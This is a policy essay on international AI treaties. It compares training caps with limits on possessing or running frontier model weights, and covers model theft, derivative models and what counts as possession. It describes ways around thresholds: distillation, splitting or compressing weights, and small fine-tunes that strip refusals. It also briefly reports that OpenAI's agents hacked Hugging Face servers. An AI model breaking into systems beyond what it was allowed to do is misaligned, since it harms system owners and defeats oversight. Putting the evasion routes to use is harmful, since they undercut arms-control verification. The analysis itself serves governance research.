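# Limiting Possession of Frontier AI Models and Limiting Their Training in International Agreements

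## Which stages of a model's life an agreement can limit

An international limit on artificial intelligence would be an agreement between states to restrict the most capable AI systems. No such treaty exists. Several research groups have drafted one, and most of the drafts cap the computation that anyone may use to train a new model. A treaty could also restrict who may hold or run a finished model above some threshold, no matter who trained it. Both approaches aim mainly at frontier models, the general-purpose models near the highest capability reached at the time. What each approach can limit depends on what happens to a model between its training and its use.

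### From training run to copied file

A model such as GPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in files. Nobody can run the model without them. The weights start out random, and a training run sets their values. The computer predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), compares its prediction with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

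The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, floating-point operations, which is a count of arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb puts the total at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Take an invented model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Its training run comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is near the frontier of a few years ago. By a 2025 estimate that MIRI's *Summary* cites, about 30 models had gone past 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 being the first. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, and the document summarises a draft treaty that its governance team published in November 2025.)

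An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that MIRI's draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, ten thousand of them would finish the example training run in 26 days. MIRI prices sixteen H100s at very roughly $500,000, so ten thousand would cost a little over $300 million to buy, though a developer can rent them for much less. The developer also needs data, engineers who can keep thousands of chips working in step, and smaller experiments before the main run. These are harder to price and, for a newcomer, probably harder to get.

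A cluster of this size is also hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect facilities of about 10 megawatts or more, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100), but may miss smaller ones.

Almost none of this is needed once the training run ends. At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Storing it requires no AI chips or special skill, and an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted data.

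Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, without changing its weights. It takes roughly 2 × N FLOP per token, so a reply of a thousand tokens takes the example model 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Its training run used as much arithmetic as 45 billion such replies. For someone running a single copy, memory is the tighter constraint. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights need at least three chips, and a standard server has eight. At MIRI's price, that server costs around $250,000, and free software handles most of the setup. Serving a hundred million users, however, takes whole data centres. Many current models are larger than the example because they store far more weights than they use for any one token, so they need more memory than their FLOP count suggests.

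Because training a model takes much more compute than running it, a limit on cluster size that is strict for training can still let models run outside monitored facilities. MIRI's draft would require states to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into such facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft prohibits training outright. But an eight-chip server falls below the cluster threshold and can already run the example model.

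Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change them through post-training, which is any further training after the first, largest run. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or reason at length, and others can use it to add a speciality or to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. A light adjustment can take hours on one server, while a developer's own post-training may be a large run by itself. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training of 10²³ FLOP, which ten thousand H100s would reach in about seven hours and sixteen H100s in six months.

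Copying is the easiest stage. A 200-gigabyte model can be sent over a ten-gigabit line in under three minutes, and the copy works as well as the original, which stays where it was. Transferring a model, whether by sale, gift, theft or publication, means copying it to someone else. A developer who publishes weights for anyone to download has made an open-weight model and has no practical way to recall the copies.

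Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without having its file, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an evasion worked out by Pistillo and Villalobos, in which a developer trains a "teacher" model above a legal threshold, never deploys it, and distils it into a marketable model below the threshold. This gets around rules that apply only to the model on the market. Someone who held an old or stolen model could use the same method to make a smaller one that attracts less attention.

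Training a model is expensive and happens once, while every later stage is comparatively cheap and can be repeated. With most weapons, each additional unit is also expensive. A second missile costs nearly as much as the first, so a state's stock stops growing when it stops producing missiles, whereas a state that stops training models can keep copying the ones it has.

### What the verbs in arms treaties would cover

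Arms treaties differ in which acts they forbid. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bars its parties from developing, producing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring or using chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar list but leaves out use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons adds the word "possess". Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them, while the five recognised nuclear states promise not to transfer them but may keep their own for the time being.

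Each of these verbs has a rough counterpart in the life of a model.

| Treaty verb | Stage of a model's life | What the stage takes |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Research and small trial runs | Skilled people, some chips |
| Produce | The main training run, large post-training runs | Thousands of chips for weeks |
| Acquire | Getting the weights by training, purchase, download or theft | From a data centre down to a network connection |
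| Possess, retain | Storing a copy | A drive |
| Stockpile | Storing many copies or many models | Several drives |
| Transfer | Sending or publishing the weights | Minutes on a fast line |
| Use | Inference | One or a few servers for a single copy, data centres for mass service |

Some weapons-treaty verbs fit AI models poorly. "Stockpile" is useful for nerve agent, where a thousand tonnes is far worse than one, but a thousand copies of the same weights add little to the first. Anyone with one copy can quickly make the rest, and the number that can run at once depends on chips. No verb clearly covers small-scale post-training. A person who downloads a model and strips out its refusals has made something new, but "produce" is an odd word for a few hours spent modifying a model someone else trained.

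### Training, possession and running limits

A training limit bans or caps training runs above a stated size. Under MIRI's draft, for example, states would report any run above 10²² FLOP to an international body and let it monitor the run. The draft would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP and any training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also prohibit deploying superintelligence and restrict some research, but day-to-day control would rest mainly on the training thresholds.

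MIRI builds on them because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas AI chips pass through a handful of firms. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML. The wider literature follows the same reasoning. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the enforcement measures in eight proposals into 34 categories, from on-site inspectors and chip registries to whistleblower protection, and none of the 34 is a method for finding or counting copies of weights. This is partly because they set out to study only hardware measures, but that choice reflects the proposed agreements themselves, which they say "largely rely on controlling the hardware".

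Limits that rely on chips become weaker as algorithms improve, because a given ability then takes less computation. The threshold has to fall, and smaller clusters start to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden clusters then fails before inspection of known sites or tracking of new chips does.

A possession limit bans or caps possession of the weights of models above a threshold, whoever trained them. For example, a rule could bar any government, company or person from keeping the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, except at sites on an agreed list. Such a rule applies to anyone who buys, downloads or steals the weights, as well as to the developer. It also has to address every model that already exists when it takes effect, which a training limit does not need to do.

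A running limit governs which models may run, who may run them, or at what scale. For example, a state might keep a frontier model but run it only in inspected data centres, on no more than a thousand H100-equivalents. Chips matter here because a stored model does nothing until someone loads it onto hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a treaty can set its threshold as processing speed (FLOP per second) instead of total FLOP, and a cap on speed limits inference as well as training, since the same chips do both.

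An agreement could combine all three, with a different threshold for each.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments have not come close to adopting any of them. So far there is only a channel for talks between the United States and China, and it is a few months old. Trade negotiators from the two countries met in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23. They set up an AI dialogue under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and held its first session, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. During Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two countries scheduled another round for November and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

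The US-China dialogue has the modest stated purpose of letting the two countries "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. (The fact sheet uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and does not mean machines that surpass humans.) Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, added that such talks must not drift towards global governance. China, by contrast, wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

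Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account mentions no limit on development. A day later, Bessent said the two sides had agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

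The agreement has little legal standing. VOA found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. In the treaty vocabulary above, it falls under "use" and covers only a narrow part of that category. Both states remain free to train, keep and copy any model, and the reports from Shenzhen contain no commitment to restrict AI development.

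Little changed in early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the White House met six companies that had signed a domestic AI accord with it, and set dates for internal controls and outside auditors, the last of them January 31, 2027. The accord does not bind any other country. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year was due within days. Before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and there has been little reason since then to disagree.

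Current diplomacy touches on who holds a model only in the case of theft. In mid-November the United States and nine partners, not including China, signed a declaration on AI supply chains, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). The US–China incident channel might also cover stolen models, but it was not yet operating then, and the September announcements had not defined "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the word would include a stolen model. Neither government has publicly answered.

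## Why a training limit does not reach stolen models

Theft is the clearest case in which a training limit and a possession limit give different results. The argument has four steps:

1. A state breaches a training limit by carrying out, or permitting, a training run above the cap.
2. Copying a finished model's weights is not a training run.
3. Whoever has a copy of the weights can use the model's abilities.
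4. So a state that steals weights can gain abilities that it may not train for, and it stays within the limit while doing so.

The first two steps depend on how a treaty defines training. The full text of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which in practice means its weights. Copying a model file does not optimise its parameters, so it falls outside the definition however large the model is.

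A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is fifty times the draft's cap of 10²⁴. It would take about 145 days on ten thousand H100s, and about 250 years on the sixteen that the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities. If a state bound by the draft stole the resulting weights, it would have the model without using any training compute of its own. It would have no run to report, and inspectors who checked every chip in the country would find no forbidden training.

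Such a model could still exist under the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they would let data centres keep running old models. The treaty's technical body could also authorise larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, and a country outside the treaty could train whatever its chips allow.

The third step is mostly right. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists only two things that a thief needs besides the weights. One is enough computing power for inference. The other is the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which a thief might infer from the weights. The report put the cost of inference at the time at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, and the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million.

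A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic was able to discover people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. Anthropic then banned their accounts. The article is about models that developers publish on purpose, but a stolen copy is just as unsupervised, because no company can see the thief's requests or cut off access.

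A stolen model, though, does not come with the staff, data and unpublished methods that would produce the next one. It may reveal some of those methods, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out in a footnote. That paper is about the theft of know-how, where, unlike with stolen models, a training limit applies before a possession limit does. Someone who steals a training method still has to train a model with it, and a training limit covers that run, while a possession limit on weights has no effect until a model above the threshold exists. But the stolen method also weakens the training limit, because a better method gets more ability out of each permitted FLOP. For language models, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

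Scher and colleagues answer the theft argument by proposing that governments stop training before anyone has made a dangerous model, so that there is nothing very dangerous to steal. If a model that could cause catastrophe merely by running already exists, they accept that a treaty must control inference as well. In August 2025 they judged that running existing models did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. That judgment does not cover the risk of a stolen model doing serious harm, which looks worse in late 2026. Besides the biological misuse, CBS News mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The systems involved were already finished or nearly finished, so a cap on future training runs would not remove them.

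The draft's ban on deploying superintelligence would apply to a state that had stolen such a system. But the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so the ban would not cover less capable stolen models. The draft also presumes that unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence, but that presumption would not apply to a state that stole a model rather than developing it.

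### Whether only a possession limit reaches theft

Rules other than possession limits can also reach stolen models. The table compares seven kinds of rule at three points in time.

| Rule | Before the theft | After the theft | If the thief modifies the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Keeps new models above the cap from existing | No effect | No effect, unless the change is itself a run above the cap |
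| Post-training cap | No effect | No effect | Forbids large changes and permits small ones |
| Ban on acquisition or transfer | Makes taking the weights unlawful | The taking remains a past breach, and passing on a copy is a new one | No effect, unless the thief passes on the result |
| Possession limit | Reduces the number of places that hold weights | The thief is in breach for as long as it keeps a copy | Still applies, if the rule covers derivative models |
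| Running limit | No effect | Applies once the thief runs the model | Applies once the thief runs the result |
| Chip limit | No effect | Restricts the scale of use | Restricts the scale of changes |
| Security duty on the original holder | Makes theft harder | May put the victim in breach, but not the thief | No effect |

(A derivative model is one that someone makes from another by further training, compression, merging or similar changes.)

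A training cap protects against the theft of future models better than any rule about copies, because nobody can steal a model that was never trained. It does not prevent the theft of a model that already exists.

Post-training rules apply only if the thief modifies the model. Under MIRI's draft, an otherwise permitted run above the reporting level of 10²² FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The reporting level is only 0.02 percent of the example model's original training compute, but it leaves room for many small modifications. If the model has 500 billion weights, a light adjustment on ten million tokens of text takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷, or 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The thief could do that about three hundred times and remain under the reporting level.

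A treaty could close part of this gap by counting the original training run toward the total. Any further training of the stolen model would then start at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the cap from the first step. The rule would also stop a lawful owner from making small repairs to an old model, which is a real drawback, and it would not restrict a thief who runs the stolen model without changing its weights.

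Unlike a training limit, a ban on acquisition would cover theft. The phrase "otherwise acquire" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would cover a stolen warhead, and the same phrase in an AI agreement would cover stolen model weights. A ban on transfer alone would miss the first theft, because it applies to whoever gives the weights away, and the victim of a theft has not given them to anyone.

Acquisition differs from possession mainly in that it ends when the copy is complete. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty does not normally apply to acts completed before it took effect, but it can apply to a situation that continues. An acquisition ban that took effect in 2028 would therefore not cover weights stolen in 2027, but a possession limit would if the thief still had them. Possession also requires less proof, because the accuser only has to show that the state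 has the weights. To prove acquisition, the accuser has to show how the state got them, and the state may claim that it found them online or bought them from someone else.

MIRI's draft has one sentence, in its article on reviews, that resembles a ban on acquiring models: parties "will not gain access to AI models they did not train", except with the owner's permission. In context, this seems to mean only that governments should not obtain each other's models through the technical body's tests. A lawyer could argue for a broader reading, but the sentence would be a weak basis for accusing a government of theft.

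Limits on running models also cover stolen weights once somebody uses them. For many purposes that may be enough, since a stored model harms nobody. But under such limits, a state could lawfully store a stolen model for years, leave the treaty, and start running it the same week. A limit on possession makes storing the weights a violation. Limits on chips restrict how much any model can do, stolen or not. How much protection they give depends on how many chips a stolen model needs to be useful.

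A security duty on the original holder is the only rule in the table that makes an existing model harder to steal while letting the owner keep it anywhere. It is useless for open-weight models because, as RAND notes, guarding particular copies of something public has no value. MIRI's draft applies such duties in a few places. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and the technical body must maintain strong security. The second duty matters because the technical body may ask for copies of models from monitored runs, including the final version, and those copies could then be stolen from it too.

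A treaty needs very few words to close the legal gap for stolen models, and at least one draft already includes most of them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. A government that stole the example model would violate the ban on possession immediately, and the ban on use when it ran the model.

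Unlike a training limit, a possession limit covers stolen models. Bans on acquiring models and limits on running them can cover stolen models too, but a possession limit also keeps the holder in breach for as long as it has the copy, even if the theft was years ago and the model has never been run.

A stolen copy of a model would be hard to find. Miotti's proposed treaty would have states report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, but it has no procedure for counting weights, so its ban on possession would depend on leaks, intelligence and luck. RAND argues that because frontier models take up terabytes, an organisation can more easily notice or prevent an unauthorised copy leaving. Once the copy is out, that advantage is gone, and finding undeclared copies is much harder. The best evidence of a stolen model may be the victim's network records, which show that the weights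 were taken but give little indication of where they are now.

### Evidence that theft is a real prospect

By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered, citing reports on Meta and Mistral. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models.

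Both leaks seem to have come through people with legitimate access, so they are weak evidence about espionage but better evidence that a leak is permanent. They also show that a possession limit's reach depends on its threshold. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so a possession limit at 10²⁴ FLOP would not have covered it.

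The evidence on theft by states is mostly expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and used their views to define five security levels. A company at level 3 can probably hold off criminal syndicates and its own disgruntled employees. Level 5 is meant to defend against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels describe what experts think would be necessary, and nobody has tested them by experiment.

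Companies rarely say where they stand on this scale. In *Security*, an undated talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, Lisa Thiergart gives her own estimate that most frontier developers have just about finished level 2 and are moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 set a security standard for more dangerous models, but the standard explicitly did not aim to stop state programmes that target the company specifically.

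The newer RAND study suggests that companies may not be able to close the gap alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that protecting know-how at the top two levels would change how a company works, requiring isolated facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and that some of this may need government help. They consider weights easier to protect because a company can keep them on a few secured servers. Governments have acknowledged the problem. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the US told agencies to work with developers against hackers and insiders, and the supply-chain declaration of November 2026 promises cooperation against theft. Neither document shows how well any company could resist a foreign intelligence service.

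A government might instead take a model from a developer in its own country, which involves no training either. RAND warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against organisations on their own soil. A possession limit would cover such a theft only if it bound the government's own agencies as well as companies. This is one reason for a prohibition to specify "civilian or military", as Miotti's does.

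It is therefore reasonable for a treaty to plan for theft by a state, although the public leaks do not prove that it has happened. A training limit would probably make theft more tempting. While training is unrestricted, a government that wants a better model can build one or wait for its companies to catch up. Under a cap, the models that already exist become the best that anyone can have, and stealing one may be the only way to get it.

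### Whether states would care about the breach

One objection to a possession limit is that it would change nothing, because governments spy on each other whatever treaties they have signed and would steal weights with or without the limit.

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into fewer networks, but it dated the decline to mid-2014, before the promise. By 2018 the US government was accusing China of continuing the thefts. The promise had no inspectors or penalties, and it covered only theft for commercial advantage, so a military that stole a model for its own use could have claimed to be keeping the promise.

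The usual reply is that treating the theft as a breach changes what other countries may do about it. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, allows a challenge inspection when there is credible information about "dangerous AI activities", and the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours. The draft defines these activities by its articles on training, chips and research. The definition does not include holding stolen weights, so a theft alone would not justify an inspection. Adding a possession limit to the definition would make the theft grounds for an inspection and possibly for the treaty's sanctions.

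But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The council's proactive decisions also need consensus, presumably including a finding that a member had broken the treaty. The reply therefore works much better against third countries and private companies than against the two states with the most capable intelligence services.

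The remaining option against those two is action by individual states. The draft lets a party take "protective actions" against work on superintelligence, normally after trade restrictions, asset restrictions or visa bans have failed. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action meets the treaty's conditions. Possession of a stolen frontier model would be doubtful grounds for such drastic action. Sanctions are more realistic, but countries can impose them without a treaty. A formal breach would mostly make it easier to persuade allies to join the sanctions.

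The more useful effect of banning possession may be on individuals. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would protect people who report violations, and would have other countries offer them and their families asylum. An engineer who learns that a ministry is running a stolen model would be protected if possession is a violation. Otherwise, the engineer would have to argue that the model poses a serious risk of human extinction, the draft's other ground for protection. That is a lot to ask of someone deciding whether to come forward. Satellites can detect little sign of a stolen file, so such reports may be the main way anyone learns of one.

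### A duty to report a loss

A treaty could also require the victim of a theft to report it. Under MIRI's draft, a state that discovers a training run above the limits must halt it and report it to the technical body. The draft's articles on training, chips and inspections contain no matching duty for missing weights. Miotti's treaty comes closer. It requires parties to report "any other issue posing a threat to global security" and gives developers a similar duty, which would presumably cover a stolen frontier model. But it also forbids anyone to hold a model above the cap, so a holder who reported the theft of one would be admitting a violation. A reporting duty works better in a treaty that lets some holders keep their models.

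The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material offers a precedent for reporting theft to other countries. When someone steals nuclear material, a state must inform, as soon as possible, other states that appear to be concerned. Domestic rules on AI have started to require reports of theft too. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, signatories report a serious security breach, including the loss of weights, within about five days. A California law from the same year also requires reports, but it covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Under both, developers report to their own regulators, and neither obliges a government to tell another country.

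An international duty to report thefts would give the agency a date, a model to look for and a reason to ask questions. It would also make it harder for a state to hand a model's weights to an ally and later describe the transfer as theft, because a government that had not reported a theft by the deadline would have to explain why.

The obstacles to reporting a stolen model are mostly about incentives. A company that reports a theft admits that its security failed, and its government may not want to disclose how it learned of the theft. A state could also invent a theft to get inspectors into a rival's data centres. A workable rule might require a short confidential notice within a few days, naming the model but not a suspect, and then technical evidence before anyone could use the notice to request an inspection. Even then, the duty would cover only thefts that the owner notices. Copying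 a model leaves the original in place, and a good intelligence service would try to leave no other sign.

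## What counts as possessing a model

Miotti's draft treaty bans possession of models above a threshold but does not define "possession". The ordinary meaning would mostly work for a drum of nerve agent, because the drum is in one place and whoever guards it can use it. But a model can have an owner in one country, a copy on a cloud company's disks in a second, a decryption key in a third, and paying users around the world. A definition must therefore specify which files count as the model, what a person must be able to do with them, which state answers for that person, and whether ignorance is an excuse.

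### Which files count as the model

Someone who holds a complete set of weights, ready to load, clearly possesses the model. But developers usually store a large model as many separate files, each holding some of its layers, and none of these files runs alone. A rule about "the model file" would not cover someone who kept half the files on one drive and half on another. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by defining chemical weapons as toxic chemicals, munitions and specialised equipment, "together or separately", so a state cannot avoid the ban by storing its shells apart from its chemicals.

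That phrase, applied literally to weights, would count every fragment, even a single useless layer. International rules on smallpox instead limit how much of the virus's genome a laboratory may hold. It makes more sense to count parts of a model once the holder could assemble enough of them to get a working model, which may take far fewer than all of them. In 2024, Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half of the layers from several open-weight models, repaired the rest with a little further training, and found only small losses on question-answering tests. Other abilities may suffer more, but a treaty could still reasonably presume that anyone with half of a model's weights has the model.

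The test also has to include what the holder can get for free. Suppose a company trains an open-weight model much further and keeps the result secret. A thief could subtract the public weights from the secret ones and store only the differences. The difference file cannot run on its own, but anyone who has it can download the public weights and add the two together to recover the secret model.

Encrypted copies are harder to classify, because the file is useless to whoever stores it without the key. US export law already covers a similar case for other sensitive data. Under the arms-export rule reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 22.120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, access to technical data in encrypted form does not count as an export, as long as no third party gets the means of decryption. According to the text quoted on the legal news site JD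 Supra, the encryption must be at least as strong as a standard 128-bit cipher, and nobody may deliberately store the data in Russia or other listed countries. The rules for civilian technology, the *Export Administration Regulations*, have a separate section on transferring "access information", such as keys and passwords.

These rules largely control access to the key rather than the file. A possession limit could do the same, so that an encrypted model counts as held by whoever can obtain the key. The list of excluded countries shows the weakness in this approach, which is that an unfriendly party storing an encrypted copy would have a working model if the key leaked. Whoever stores an encrypted copy should therefore still have some duty to report it.

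Compression is a simpler case, and a compressed copy has to count as the model it came from. If the definition depended on file size or numerical precision, anyone could evade it in an afternoon. Rounding each weight of the 200-gigabyte example model from two bytes to half a byte shrinks it to 50 gigabytes, which fits on one H100 instead of three, usually with only a modest loss of ability. Some developers now publish their models in this compressed form.

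### When a derivative model still counts

A compressed copy is one kind of derivative model, and most other kinds come from further training. The holder of a covered model can slightly change every weight with a few hours of training. If an agreement treats the result as a new model and counts only that short training run, any holder can evade the possession limit.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, set a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning. Below it, the original developer would have remained responsible for the modified model. Above it, if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million, whoever did it would have become the developer of a new regulated model. These rules decided who was responsible for a modified model. They would have been odd as a possession rule, because someone who runs an altered copy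 has a dangerous model regardless of who is responsible for making it safe.

The Californian law of 2025 that also deals with stolen weights is closer to what a treaty needs. It defines a frontier model by 10²⁶ operations and counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Extended to everyone who might modify a model, this becomes a rule of inheritance:

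**A derivative model's training compute is the sum of all the training runs in its ancestry, with each run counted once.**

If the possession limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a stolen model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train is still covered after a light adjustment of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, because the total barely changes. Counting each training run only once matters for merged models, which people make by averaging the weights of two other models. Suppose two developers each spend 10²³ FLOP on post-training the same public model, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a third person merges the results. The merged model's ancestry contains three runs that add up to 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the limit. Adding the two parents' totals would count the public model twice and give 1.22 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the limit, even though the merged model is probably not much better than either parent.

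If a training limit counted the compute used to train the original model, it would block small repairs to old models. A possession limit avoids this problem because it already covered the model before the repair.

But inheritance alone covers too many models. If someone cut a 500-billion-weight model down to one billion weights and retrained it to sort invoices, the result would still count as a 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model. The treaty therefore needs an exemption, and the simplest is to let the holder submit the derivative to the treaty's agency, which would release it if tests showed it to be no more capable than models that anyone may hold. The burden should fall on the holder, who knows how the model was made. An inspector who has both sets of weights can often tell that one descends from the other, because light post-training changes the weights very little. Without the parent model, or after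 heavy retraining, descent is much harder to establish.

Distillation does not fit the inheritance rule, because the smaller "student" model contains none of the larger "teacher" model's weights. A treaty could also count the computation used to generate the teacher's outputs, but this would make almost no difference. If a teacher with 500 billion weights generates ten billion tokens, that takes about 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰, or 10²² FLOP. Training a 30-billion-weight student on them takes another 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total is about a thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit. Counting the teacher's whole training run toward the student could close this gap in principle, but so much text on the internet now comes from AI models that nearly every new model would count as descended from a covered one.

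It is probably best to treat a distilled model as new and regulate it through training rules and capability tests. This leaves a gap, because a thief could distil a stolen model, delete the original and keep the distilled model, which the possession limit would not cover.

### Owning, storing, running and using

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to destroy the chemical weapons "it owns or possesses" (Irish Treaty Series, 2000). Both verbs are useful for AI models, because a thief possesses weights without owning them, and a ministry that pays someone else to store its model still owns it. Ownership would be a poor test by itself because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, and a treaty should not have to wait for the courts to decide.

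Possession of a digital file is usually a matter of control. The UK Ministry of Justice's guidance *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (October 2026), which covers new offences involving pornographic images, equates possession of an image, in most cases, with "custody or control" of the file. A customer could therefore possess a picture kept in a personal cloud account. The law does not define possession, so each court will decide on the facts. The guidance does not discuss whether the cloud company possesses the file too.

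It helps to separate custody of an AI model from control of it. A company that stores an encrypted model without the key can only delete the file or pass it on. Someone with the key can run, copy and change the model, perhaps from another continent. The danger comes from the key holder, so a person should count as possessing a model if they can copy its weights in readable form, or can run it without anyone else's continuing permission. A company that only stores the encrypted file would be a custodian, with lighter duties.

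The second half of this test is meant for sealed systems. A developer might sell a defence ministry a locked server that runs a model offline and never reveals the weights. The ministry cannot copy the model, but it effectively possesses the model if nobody else can switch the server off. If the server stops working unless the developer renews its licence every day, the ministry only has access to the model.

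Ordinary users only have access to a model, but governments can restrict that as well. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic turned off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, but objected that a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

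About two weeks later the department allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). On June 30 it dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026). According to the department's letter, quoted by Cyber Security News in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic no longer needs a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export". A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner already in the country. The phrase may be standard wording, so it is weak evidence that US law treats typing a question into a model as an export. The licence requirement clearly created a practical burden, though. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies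 to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality.

A treaty should not count access to a model without its weights as possession. Anthropic could cut off every customer because none of them had the weights, but nobody could have cut off people who had copies. Counting users as possessors would also make hundreds of millions of people holders of frontier models, which would make declarations of possession meaningless. A rule about which foreigners may use a model is a limit on running it.

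### Which state answers for a copy

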